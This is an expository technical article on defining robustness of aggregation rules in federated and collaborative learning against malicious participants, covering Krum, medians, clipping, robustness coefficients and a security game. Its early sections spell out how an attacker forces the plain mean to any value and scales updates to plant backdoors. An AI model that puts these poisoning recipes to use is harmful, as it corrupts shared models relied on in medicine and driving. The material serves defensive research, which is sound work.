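# Defining robustness against malicious participants in collaborative learning

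## How collaborative learning works and what a malicious participant can do

In collaborative learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. These participants may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each trains on its own data and sends out only an update, a list of numbers used to adjust the shared model. The best-known form is federated learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) traces the name to 2016 and lists early uses in Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" recogniser, as well as uses between organisations in drug discovery and the analysis of health records.

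Because participants keep their data private, nobody else can easily tell whether they computed their updates honestly. A manipulated model may be a tolerable risk in advertising, but in medical diagnosis or automated driving a wrong output can lead to deaths. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, find many proposals for collaborative training in these two high-risk fields. For almost a decade, researchers have therefore designed robust aggregators, which are rules for combining updates that limit the effect of malicious ones, but they have not agreed on what "robust" means.

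### One round of training

A model's weights are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine its answer to any input. The loss measures how wrong those answers are on a given set of data, and training is the search for weights that make the loss small. The gradient, which guides this search, has one entry for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

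With a server in charge, a round runs as follows. The server picks a group of participants and sends them the current weights w. Each participant computes an update θ on its own data, either a gradient or the set of weights it reaches after several steps of descent, and sends it back. The server's aggregator merges the updates into one vector, and the server changes the model accordingly. If the updates θ₁, …, θₙ are gradients, the new weights are

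w − γ · A(θ₁, …, θₙ),

where A is the aggregator and γ a small number that sets the length of the step. The new weights go out at the start of the next round. In federated averaging, the standard method, A is the mean, weighted by the amount of data each participant holds. For mobile devices Avent and colleagues put a typical training run at 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, out of a population of at least a million. When the participants are organisations, there are seldom more than a hundred, and most of them take part in every round.

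Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined result. This protects participants from a server that tries to learn about their data from their updates, but it also hides the individual updates that many robust aggregators need to compare.

Participants can also train without a server. Each one sends its update to its neighbours in a network, receives theirs and combines them with its own, most simply by averaging. There is no single shared model, but the models of honest participants gradually become more alike. A participant with four neighbours combines only five updates, including its own, so one malicious neighbour has far more influence on the result than it would if a server combined thousands of updates. The basic procedure also allows a malicious participant to send a different update to each neighbour.

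### Why the plain mean fails

Suppose five participants train a model with a single weight. Four are honest and send the updates 2, 3, 4 and 7. A good aggregator should output something near their mean, the honest average, which is 4. The fifth participant wants the output to be −100. It adds up the honest updates to get 16, then sends 5 × (−100) − 16 = −516. The five updates now sum to −500, so their mean is −100. The same calculation works for any other target.

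Weighting the updates does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the same result for vectors of any length and for every linear rule, meaning every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number λᵢ and adds up the results. To force the output U, participant n sends

θₙ = (U − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙ₋₁θₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The server could disarm this participant by setting λₙ to zero, but then it would have to know whom to silence.

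The recipe makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows what everyone else is about to send, but an attacker can do nearly as well without this knowledge. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tests an attack in which the malicious participant first trains the model it wants the server to have. It then sends the difference between that model and the current one, multiplied by a factor large enough to cancel the averaging. If 30 participants with equal amounts of data take part and the server applies the average in full, the factor is 30. Late in training, the honest participants' updates are small, so the result is close to the attacker's model.

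By contrast, the median, the middle value after sorting, stays between 3 and 4 whatever the fifth participant sends. With −516 in the list, the sorted updates are −516, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the median is 3. If the attacker sent a million instead, the median would be 4. More generally, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, the median of n numbers always lies between two honest values if n > 2f, where f is the number of malicious participants, but three attackers out of five can set it to any value.

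### The basic aggregators

Real updates have many entries, so a middle value can be defined in several ways. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each entry separately. The trimmed mean works on each entry too, dropping a fixed share of the largest values and of the smallest and averaging the rest. Either rule can produce a vector that no participant sent. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

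The geometric median of the updates, treated as points in space, is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It withstands arbitrary corruption of updates that carry less than half the total weight. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) showed how to approximate it with a few runs of secure averaging, so that the server doesn't need to see individual updates. This takes about three times the usual amount of communication.

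Krum outputs one of the updates it receives. An obvious way to choose would be to take the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers defeat this: one sends a vector so remote that it drags the mean of all updates far away, and the other sends that mean, which then wins. Krum avoids the trap by ignoring remote updates. It scores each update by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours only and outputs the update with the lowest score, on condition that n > 2f + 2. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, a definition that Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use in their recent analysis; a common choice of m is n − f. (They also count one neighbour more in the score.)

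Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit M to length M, without changing its direction, and then averages the updates. It replaces each update θ with θ / max(1, ‖θ‖/M), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.

The table shows the results of applying these rules to four honest updates (2, 3, 4 and 7) and one malicious update, which is crude in one column and discreet in the other. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, Krum uses the original score with f = 1, Multi-Krum averages four updates, and the clipping limit is 5.

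| Aggregator | Fifth update is −516 | Fifth update is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −100 | 3.6 |
| Median (coordinate-wise or geometric) | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 3 |
| Krum | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum | 4 | 2.75 |
| Norm clipping | 1.8 | 3.2 |

When the attacker sends −516, every robust rule does much better than the plain mean. Clipping does worst among the robust rules because the attacker's value still shifts the average after it is clipped. In the second column, the attacker copies the lowest honest value. Krum outputs that value, Multi-Krum keeps the copy and discards the honest 7, and the plain mean comes closer to the honest average of 4 than any of the robust rules. Multi-Krum discards values far from the others on the assumption that they are malicious, but here the honest 7, perhaps sent by a participant with unusual data, is further from the others than the attacker's value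 is.

Few collaborative learning systems in use have defences such as robust aggregation. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms and found a robust aggregator, such as Krum, among the listed security guarantees of only three. One reason is cost, and another is doubt about whether the attackers described in the research literature exist.

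### What the attacker can do

The strongest attacker assumed is the Byzantine participant, which may send anything, knows the aggregator in use and may collude with others. The name comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine failure means that a machine behaves arbitrarily. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that it sees the honest participants' updates before choosing its own. Weaker attackers differ from it in number, knowledge, access and aim.

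Experiments on attacks that aim at general damage commonly make 20 to 50 per cent of the participants malicious, far more than is likely in practice. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected in *Back to the Drawing Board* that controlling a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean controlling 250 million phones. They considered 0.1 per cent realistic for an attacker who only tampers with data and 0.01 per cent for one who must break into the devices. Random selection further limits how many malicious participants take part in each round. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the server draws 10 of 100 participants each round, and an attacker needs to control roughly 70 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four malicious ones into a round.

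These figures assume that the attacker has to take over real devices, but it might create fake participants instead. *Back to the Drawing Board* excludes that possibility because a service that cannot keep out fake accounts should fix that first. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake participant at about $1 and a compromised one at about $100. In its simulation with 3,400 genuine participants and norm clipping, adding 179 fakes, 5 per cent of the total, lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The same share of compromised participants lowered it by 3.0 points at nearly a hundred times the cost. With 1,458 fakes, or 30 per cent, the loss was 17 points. A high malicious share is therefore implausible only where joining is hard. Among organisations, one dishonest hospital out of ten already makes up 10 per cent, although contracts and the risk of being caught may restrain it.

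An attacker's knowledge depends on its position in the system. Raynal and Troncoso assume it knows at least the public training settings and the updates its neighbours send it. In federated learning, an attacker on a selected device also sees the current model, because the server sends it to that device. Honest participants' updates from the same round are harder to get. Chen and colleagues consider attacks that need them impractical, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant and might then miss the deadline. Theorems usually assume the attacker has these updates anyway, because a guarantee against an all-knowing attacker also holds against attackers who know less.

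Two kinds of attack differ in what the attacker can access. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for example by swapping labels, and the device then computes its update correctly from that data. In update poisoning, also called model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Update poisoning is stronger because some updates can't be produced by any data. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who writes the update can submit a gradient of 1,000, which no choice of data would produce.

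Their experiments with plain averaging show the gap between data poisoning and update poisoning. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of participants lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent, while update poisoning by only 0.01 per cent lowered it to 73.4. They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is a generous reading of a ten-point loss, though the loss was under four points on one of their two other datasets, and the model never collapsed as the result on linear rules would allow. Five years later, Chen and colleagues repeated attacks under practical constraints and found that the outcomes were unstable and depended on the dataset. Several attacks that look strong in idealised tests lost their effect or visibly harmed the model's ordinary performance.

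Some attackers want to avoid visible harm. An untargeted attack aims to cause general damage, such as lower accuracy on all inputs, while a targeted attack aims to cause a specific error. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. In a standard example, used by Avent and colleagues, the model labels green cars as birds and every other car correctly. The trigger may be a small mark that the attacker adds to a picture, or it may be the colour of the car, in which case nobody needs to alter the picture. A keyboard with a backdoor might suggest a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

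Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect than targeted ones because they reduce overall performance. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a company whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85, so a modest loss may go unnoticed for a long time. Both can be right, depending on the size of the loss and whether the company has anything to compare its model with. Some attacks are also hard to classify as targeted or untargeted, such as one that spoils the model for everyone except a few participants.

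A malicious server can send out any model, so no aggregator it runs will constrain it. Raynal and Troncoso leave this case out.

A robust aggregator must do more than resist attack, since, as Yin and colleagues point out, a server that always outputs zero is immune but learns nothing. One kind of definition requires the output to stay close to the average of the honest updates, and allows a larger gap when those updates differ more among themselves. Another, which Raynal and Troncoso express as a security game, requires that a participant be able to tell a malicious update from an honest one with the information it has. A third bounds the harm to the finished model rather than to a single round, for instance by guaranteeing that the model's answer to a given input stays correct as long as the number of malicious participants is below a threshold.

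## Robustness as closeness to the honest participants

Most definitions of robustness in Byzantine machine learning, which studies training with malicious participants, limit how far the aggregator's output can be from the honest average, which is the result the server would get without the malicious participants. The limit must hold whatever the malicious participants send.

### The case for a worst-case bound

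Experiments can't show that an aggregator is safe, because the next attacker may try something new. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 17 participants, of whom four were malicious and the rest held very different data from one another. With Krum as the aggregator, the model's best accuracy was 87 per cent under one attack and 10 per cent under another, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Testing only the first attack would have made Krum look good. A theorem that holds for every possible set of malicious updates also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet.

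The approach also separates the analysis of training from the analysis of the aggregator. One proof shows that training succeeds with any aggregator whose output stays close enough to the honest average, so anyone who designs a new aggregator has to analyse only a single round of it. Before this common standard, researchers made very different assumptions. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, argue that this made results impossible to compare and hid unexpected failures.

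The honest average is a sensible target because gradient descent tolerates small errors. If the aggregated update is near the honest average in every round, training reduces the honest participants' loss almost as it would have without attackers. The server doesn't need to identify the attackers. It can keep a malicious update that falls among the honest ones, since that update can shift the result only a little in that round.

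### From direction to distance

Blanchard and colleagues introduced an early definition, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, together with Krum. They assume that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, so that each honest update is a random vector whose expected value is the true gradient g. Take an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. An aggregator A is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if two conditions hold whatever the f malicious participants send. The first is

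⟨E[A], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0,

where E[A] is the expected output and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. The second condition limits how often the output can be very large. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖A‖ʳ must stay below a bound made up of the same kinds of averages for an honest update. The first condition makes the average step lead downhill, the second limits the damage from unlucky rounds, and from the two together Blanchard and colleagues derived convergence.

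This definition controls the direction of the output much better than its error. An expected output of g/10 satisfies the definition with sin α = 0.9, although the model then learns at a tenth of the proper speed. Krum satisfies the definition only while the random variation among honest updates, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, is smaller than the length of g. Late in training, g shrinks towards zero but the variation does not, so the guarantee stops holding as the model approaches a good solution.

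Karimireddy and colleagues showed that a bounded output can still be bad, although boundedness was enough for much of classical robust statistics. In their example, an odd number of honest participants each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected value is 0, and the plain mean approaches it as the number of participants grows. Krum and the median always output +1 or −1, regardless of that number. In a more realistic test, images of digits were spread over 16 honest participants, with half the images showing one digit, a quarter showing a second, and so on. Krum and both kinds of median reached about 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they ignored the other eight.

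Their own definition therefore includes the size of the error. Suppose that the malicious fraction f/n is at most δ, that the honest updates are independent, and that the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most ρ². An aggregator is (δ, c)-robust if

E‖A − honest average‖² ≤ c · (f/n) · ρ².

Here δ is the breakdown point and c measures the quality of the output. Without attackers, the right-hand side is zero, so the aggregator must return the exact average, which rules out Krum and the medians. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no aggregator can achieve an error below the order of (f/n) · ρ², so the bound is optimal up to a constant factor.

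Karimireddy and colleagues satisfy this definition with a rule called centred clipping. It starts from a guess, such as the previous round's output, shortens each update's difference from the guess to a fixed maximum length, then moves the guess by the average of the shortened differences. The proof covers malicious fractions up to δ = 0.1 and gives c = 4,000. With a tenth of the participants malicious, the squared error can be as large as 400ρ², or an error 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make the constant small, so their theorem shows how the error grows with f and ρ but is of little use for predicting its size in a real system.

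The definition does lead to convergence. Karimireddy and colleagues let each participant send a running average of its recent gradients, a precaution against attacks that build up over many rounds. With any (δ, c)-robust aggregator, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, then falls roughly in proportion to

σ · √((1 + c·f) / (n·T)),

where σ² is the variance of a single honest gradient. More rounds make this as small as one likes. The result depends on the assumption that all honest participants draw from the same data source, and hospitals or phone users seldom do.

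### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues removed probability from the definition altogether. For a set S of participants, write avg(S) for the average of their updates and var(S) for the variance, the average squared distance of these updates from avg(S). An aggregator is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates θ₁, …, θₙ and every set S of n − f participants,

‖A(θ₁, …, θₙ) − avg(S)‖² ≤ κ · var(S).

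The inequality has to hold for every set S because one of these sets is the honest one and the server can't tell which. The honest updates no longer need to be random, independent or drawn from the same source, and the bound holds in every round instead of on average.

The new definition also measures honest disagreement more tightly. An earlier definition, (f, λ)-resilient averaging, allowed an error of up to λ times the largest distance between any two honest updates, so one unusual honest participant could loosen the bound. The new definition uses the variance, which averages over all honest participants and is less sensitive to any one of them. Every (f, κ)-robust aggregator also satisfies the earlier definition, with λ = √(κ/2), and a 2022 version of Karimireddy and colleagues' definition, with c = κn/(2f).

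Blanchard and colleagues' condition on direction also follows if the honest updates are independent draws with mean g and variance s². Then ‖E[A] − g‖ is at most √κ · s, and their inequality holds with sin α = √κ · s/‖g‖ as long as this ratio is below 1. The ratio grows as g shrinks, so the condition can still fail late in training, which is the weakness noted earlier. The bound on the distance remains valid to the end of training.

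One defect remained. An aggregator that is (f, 5)-robust is also (f, 6)-robust, so a published κ may reflect a clumsy proof and not a weak aggregator, and comparing two aggregators by their published values can mislead. Bareilles and colleagues therefore defined the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works:

κ*(A) = sup ‖A(θ₁, …, θₙ) − avg(S)‖² / var(S),

where the supremum, the least upper bound, runs over all possible updates and all sets S of n − f participants. The definition leaves out the case in which numerator and denominator are both zero. Any single example gives a lower bound on κ*, while an upper bound takes a proof that covers all examples. An aggregator's coefficient is known exactly only when the two meet. Bareilles and colleagues call κ* "an" optimal notion of robustness and not "the" optimal one, because closeness to the honest average is not the only quality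 one might want.

### A limit for every aggregator

No aggregator can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* needs only zeros and ones.

Let n − f participants send 0 and the other f send 1. Perhaps the n − f participants who sent 0 are the honest ones. Their variance is 0, so the definition forces the output to be exactly 0. But perhaps the honest participants are the f who sent 1 together with n − 2f of those who sent 0, and the attackers sent the remaining f zeros. The server receives the same numbers either way, so its output is still 0. For this second set,

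avg(S) = f/(n − f) and var(S) = f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

The squared error is (f/(n − f))². Dividing it by the variance gives f/(n − 2f), and κ* cannot be smaller than that.

Suppose n = 10 and f = 2, and eight participants send 0 while two send 1. If the two who send 1 are malicious, the honest inputs are all 0, so a robust aggregator must output 0. If they are honest and two of the others are malicious, the honest average is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The squared error of outputting 0 is then 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ* is at least 0.33 for every aggregator. If n were 2f or less, the inputs could be split so that the honest participants might all have sent 0 or all have sent 1. The aggregator would have to output both values at once, so no aggregator can be (f, κ)-robust, for any κ, without an honest majority.

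The attackers in this example send exactly what most honest participants send. The error arises because the aggregator has to treat two honest participants with unusual updates as if they were the attackers.

### Krum, Multi-Krum and their rivals

For Krum with an even number of participants, Bareilles and colleagues proved that

(n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) ≤ κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f).

When n is odd, the lower bound is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). With n = 10 and f = 2, the coefficient lies between 8/8 = 1 and 5.83 × 8/6 = 7.77. The lower bound comes from a case where four honest participants send 1, the other four send 0, and the two attackers also send 0. Krum outputs 0 because six of the ten updates are 0. The honest average is 0.5, and both the squared error and the variance are 0.25, so their ratio is 1.

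At this size the gain over earlier work is slight, since *Fixing by Mixing* had already bounded Krum's coefficient between 1 and 8. With f = 3 the lower bound improves more, from 0.75 to 1.33.

For Multi-Krum, nobody had proved any robustness before, although practitioners generally prefer it to Krum. When it averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores, and n > 3f, Bareilles and colleagues obtain

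4f/(n − 2f) ≤ κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

With n = 10 and f = 2, the lower bound is 8/6 = 1.33 and the upper bound is (8/6) × (0.866 + 0.707 + 0.25)² = 4.43.

In the example behind the lower bound, two honest participants send −1, six send 0, and two attackers send a value just below 1. The attackers' values are slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, so they get better scores than the two values of −1. Multi-Krum therefore drops both values of −1, keeps the attackers' values and outputs almost 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

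These theorems do not settle whether Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum. Its upper bound is lower, as the experiments would suggest, but the two ranges overlap at n = 10 and, according to the formulas, for every n and f. Multi-Krum's proven upper bound falls below Krum's only when it averages enough updates, about 17 per cent of them when attackers are few.

Other aggregators have better guarantees. *Fixing by Mixing* gives upper bounds of 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² for both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, and 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) for the trimmed mean. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule related to centred clipping and to the Huber estimator, a classical compromise between mean and median. When attackers are few, this last bound is about twice the universal lower bound. The table gives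 the bounds on κ* for ten participants and two attackers.

| Aggregator | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any aggregator | 0.33 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1 | 7.77 |
| Median (coordinate-wise or geometric) | 1 | 7.11 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 8 updates | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Huber-type rule | 0.33 | 1 |

If the server knew which participants were honest and copied the update of one of them at random, its expected squared error would equal the variance, which corresponds to κ = 1. An upper bound of 7.77 therefore doesn't prove that Krum does better than this.

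The upper bounds also predict experimental results poorly. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes a preliminary step, nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, itself included. After this step, an aggregator with coefficient κ has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). Mixing lowers Krum's upper bound from 5.9 to 0.56 with 1,000 participants and 10 attackers, but raises it from 7.77 to 17.5 with 10 participants and 2 attackers.

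Mixing improved accuracy in an experiment with 17 participants and four attackers, although the argument above suggests that it should be useless in small systems. Under the worst of five attacks, it raised accuracy from 10 to 70 per cent with Krum and from 27 to 79 per cent with the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain the improvement for the trimmed mean, whose worst-case coefficient was already of the best possible order. A small κ is still a valuable guarantee, but aggregators with a smaller proven κ may not perform better.

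### How the coefficient enters the trained model's error

Everything so far concerns a single round, but users care about the model at the end of training. Let ℓ(w) be the honest loss, the average of the honest participants' losses at weights w. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, define a training algorithm as (f, ε)-resilient if, despite f Byzantine participants, it produces weights ŵ with

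ℓ(ŵ) − min ℓ ≤ ε.

For neural networks, finding the lowest possible loss is generally too hard even without attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* therefore uses a weaker condition, ‖∇ℓ(ŵ)‖² ≤ ε, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the honest loss. A small gradient means no small step would improve the model much. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) add random noise during training to protect privacy, and require a small excess loss only on average over that randomness.

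The link between κ and ε takes a few lines. When updates are gradients, the honest average is ∇ℓ(w). Suppose that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds a number G², which measures heterogeneity. An (f, κ)-robust aggregator then satisfies, in every round,

‖A − ∇ℓ(w)‖² ≤ κG².

Suppose also that the loss is smooth, so that a change in the weights alters the gradient by at most L times the length of that change, and let the step length γ be 1/L. A standard calculation shows that the new weights w′ satisfy

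ℓ(w′) ≤ ℓ(w) − ‖∇ℓ(w)‖²/(2L) + ‖A − ∇ℓ(w)‖²/(2L).

The middle term is the progress that honest gradient descent would make, and the last is the most that attackers can undo. Adding up this inequality over T rounds, starting from weights w₀, gives

average of ‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≤ κG² + 2L(ℓ(w₀) − min ℓ)/T.

Longer training removes the second term but not the first, so halving the aggregator's coefficient κ halves the error that remains in the bound. *Fixing by Mixing* has 4κG² instead of κG² because the server there has to choose one set of weights to keep. It doesn't have access to the honest gradient, so it keeps the weights for which the aggregator's output had the smallest norm.

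A fixed limit G² on the variance is unrealistic even for simple models. Suppose that two participants fit a line through the origin, one with the single data point (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). The gradient of the first grows in proportion to the slope w, while the gradient of the second is always 0, so their variance, w²/4, has no upper limit. *Robust Distributed Learning* therefore lets the variance grow with the gradient, up to G² + B²‖∇ℓ(w)‖². The part of the error that remains becomes

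κG²/(1 − κB²),

on condition that κB² < 1. If the loss also satisfies 2μ(ℓ(w) − min ℓ) ≤ ‖∇ℓ(w)‖² for some positive number μ, the excess loss itself falls towards κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)), which gives (f, ε)-resilience in the stricter form. Beyond a certain degree of heterogeneity, no aggregator has a κ small enough for the condition.

The server can treat the output of an (f, κ)-robust aggregator as an inexact gradient, with a squared error of at most κG² + κB²‖∇ℓ(w)‖². Gaucher and colleagues could therefore apply an existing theorem about gradient descent with inexact gradients, without mentioning attackers. If κ is within a constant factor of the universal limit and the malicious fraction is small enough, the resulting error is, up to a constant, the lowest that any algorithm can reach. They found it "somehow surprising" that the aggregator's output is enough, since one might have expected the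 server to need more information, such as the identities of the participants. The same reduction let them adapt faster training methods to Byzantine participants. It assumes that participants compute exact gradients over all their data. When they use small random samples, as is usual, the server does need to follow individual participants across rounds to reach the lowest error.

For small groups, however, the guarantee can be weaker than what a participant could achieve alone. A participant that trains alone until its gradient vanishes reaches weights where the squared length of ∇ℓ equals the squared difference between its gradient and the honest average. This is at most G² if its data are no more unusual than average. Krum's guarantee with ten participants and two attackers is 7.77G², even after unlimited training. The actual result may be far better than this upper bound, but the theorem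 alone does not show that such a participant would benefit from joining.

### Where the output may lie

Researchers in distributed computing express closeness differently, through a validity condition. In the agreement protocols they study, computers must settle on a common value even though some of them are faulty. The validity condition specifies the region where this value must lie, given the honest inputs. It does not involve variance or any assumption about the data.

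The classical one is convex validity. The output must lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between its points. In one dimension this is the stretch from the smallest honest value to the largest. In d dimensions, convex validity is possible only if

f < n/(d + 1).

An example with three participants and a model with two weights shows why. Suppose that the three updates form a triangle and that one participant may be malicious. Any two participants could be the honest pair, and the convex hull of their updates is the side of the triangle between them. Because the server cannot identify the honest pair, its output would have to lie on all three sides, and no such point exists. A model with a million weights would need more than a million participants to withstand even one attacker.

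Box validity applies the one-dimensional condition to each weight separately, so each entry of the output lies between the smallest and largest honest values for that entry. The coordinate-wise median satisfies it whenever n > 2f. If three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and nobody attacks, the median is (0, 0, 0), which lies inside the box but outside the convex hull. When the number of weights d is large, a corner of the box can be very far from every honest update. If the smallest ball containing all honest updates has radius r, a point in the box may lie up to √d · r from the ball's centre, which is a thousand times the radius for a model with a million weights.

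The box and the convex hull can also be too narrow. If half of the honest participants send (0, 0) and the other half send (0, 1), both regions are the line segment between these two points. An output of (0.001, 0.5) would then be invalid, although it is only 0.001 away from the midpoint.

To avoid both problems, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, use the smallest enclosing ball itself. If the output has to lie strictly within the ball, little changes. They proved that this is impossible with (d + 1)f − d participants or fewer, provided f is at least d − 1, so the requirement still grows with the number of weights. Their relaxed form enlarges the ball by a factor c:

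‖A − centre‖ ≤ c · r.

An honest majority, n > 2f, is then enough in any number of dimensions, and c can stay below √2, or about 1.41.

The rule that achieves this, MinMax-MEB, considers every group of n − f participants, since any of them might be the honest one. It finds the smallest ball around each group's updates and measures how far a candidate point lies outside each ball, relative to the ball's radius. It outputs the point for which the largest of these relative distances is smallest. With ten participants and two attackers, there are 45 groups to check. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, there are about 5 × 10²⁰, which is too many to check, so the rule is only a theoretical result at that size.

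Aggregators that need less computation satisfy the condition with larger factors. Cambus and colleagues proved a factor of c = 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) for the geometric median, which is 2.67 for ten participants and two attackers. They proved a factor of (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f), or 4.33 in the same case, for the medoid, which is the received update with the smallest total distance to the others. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that are closest together, has a factor of only 1 + 2f/(n − f), or 1.5, but finding those updates exactly requires choosing among the same enormous number of groups.

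The honest average always lies inside the enclosing ball, so an output that satisfies the relaxed condition is at most (c + 1) · r away from that average. The variance of the honest updates is never more than r², so every (f, κ)-robust aggregator satisfies the relaxed condition with c = 1 + √κ. The converse guarantee is much weaker because r² can be many times the variance. Satisfying the relaxed condition with a factor c guarantees only that κ* is at most (c + 1)² · (n − f), a bound that grows with the number of participants.

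The reason is that the ball must contain every honest update, however unusual. Suppose 99 honest participants send 0 and one honest participant sends 1. The honest average is 0.01, but the smallest enclosing ball stretches from 0 to 1. With a factor of √2, any output between −0.21 and 1.21 is valid. An aggregator with κ = 1 would have to output a value between −0.09 and 0.11.

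## Robustness as telling malicious updates from honest ones

An aggregator can stay close to the honest average and still let an attacker plant a backdoor. Suppose a model has a million weights and honest updates typically vary by 0.001 in each of them. Their total variance is 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1, so the output of an aggregator with κ = 1 may differ from the honest average by a distance of 1. If an attacker puts all of this error into one weight, that weight moves by a thousand times its normal variation, and the aggregator still meets the definition of robustness.

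Raynal and Troncoso (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) start instead from a participant's decision about whether an incoming update is safe to use. They want a definition that covers any strategic attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and adapts to it. They say that none of the recent work on new attacks and defences formally proves robustness against such an attacker. Theorems about closeness do hold for every possible set of malicious updates, so this criticism is fair only if robustness means freedom from harmful errors.

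They also ask whether participants still gain from joining, which a bound on κ alone does not guarantee.

### How a security game works

Cryptographers define security through games. A challenger sets a task according to fixed rules, and a player, by convention called the adversary, tries to solve it. In a standard game for encryption, the player names two messages. The challenger secretly picks one by coin toss, encrypts it and gives the player the result. The player then guesses which message it was. The encryption is secure if no player with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance. Because the rules do not list the methods a player may use, the definition also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

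Some games include oracles, which supply something on request, such as an encrypted message, without revealing how they produced it. With an oracle, a definition can leave one component unspecified, such as an attacker's strategy.

The player's advantage measures success. When there are two possible answers,

advantage = 2 · Pr[the player is right] − 1.

Guessing gives 0, being right three times out of four gives 0.5, and never being wrong gives 1. (Raynal and Troncoso write 0.5 for a player who does no better than chance. That is the probability of being right, and it corresponds to an advantage of 0.)

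### The R-IND game

R-IND stands for robustness indistinguishability. The player is an honest participant that has to judge an update, or the server in federated learning. Raynal and Troncoso keep the name "adversary" for this player, which can confuse readers, since the real attacker sits inside one of the oracles. The game has five moves:

1. The challenger tosses a fair coin and records the result b as 0 or 1.
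2. It obtains an honest update θ₀ from the benign oracle.
3. It obtains a malicious update θ₁ from the malicious oracle.
4. It gives the player the update θ_b without revealing b. The player examines it, using its own data S and whatever the auxiliary oracle supplies, and answers 0 for honest or 1 for malicious.
5. The player wins if the answer equals b.

The benign oracle stands for the honest participants and the malicious oracle for the attacker. Since the malicious oracle may follow any strategy, a result that holds for every malicious oracle holds for every attacker. Both oracles have access to the threshold δ at which the player rejects updates. The auxiliary oracle stands for what the player knows beyond its own data. For example, a server may receive everybody's updates before judging any of them, while a participant in a network without a server receives only its neighbours' updates.

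A high advantage is the goal here, whereas in cryptography it usually means that a scheme is broken. A participant with an advantage of 1 could discard every malicious update and keep every honest one, so training would run as if there were no attackers. To assess a particular aggregator, the player applies that aggregator's rule.

Consider a game in which each update is a single number. Honest updates are uniform on the range from 0 to 2, and malicious ones on the range from 1 to 3. The player answers "malicious" if the number is above a threshold t. With a fair coin, the advantage equals the share of malicious updates caught minus the share of honest updates wrongly accused. For t between 1 and 2, this is

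(3 − t)/2 − (2 − t)/2 = 0.5.

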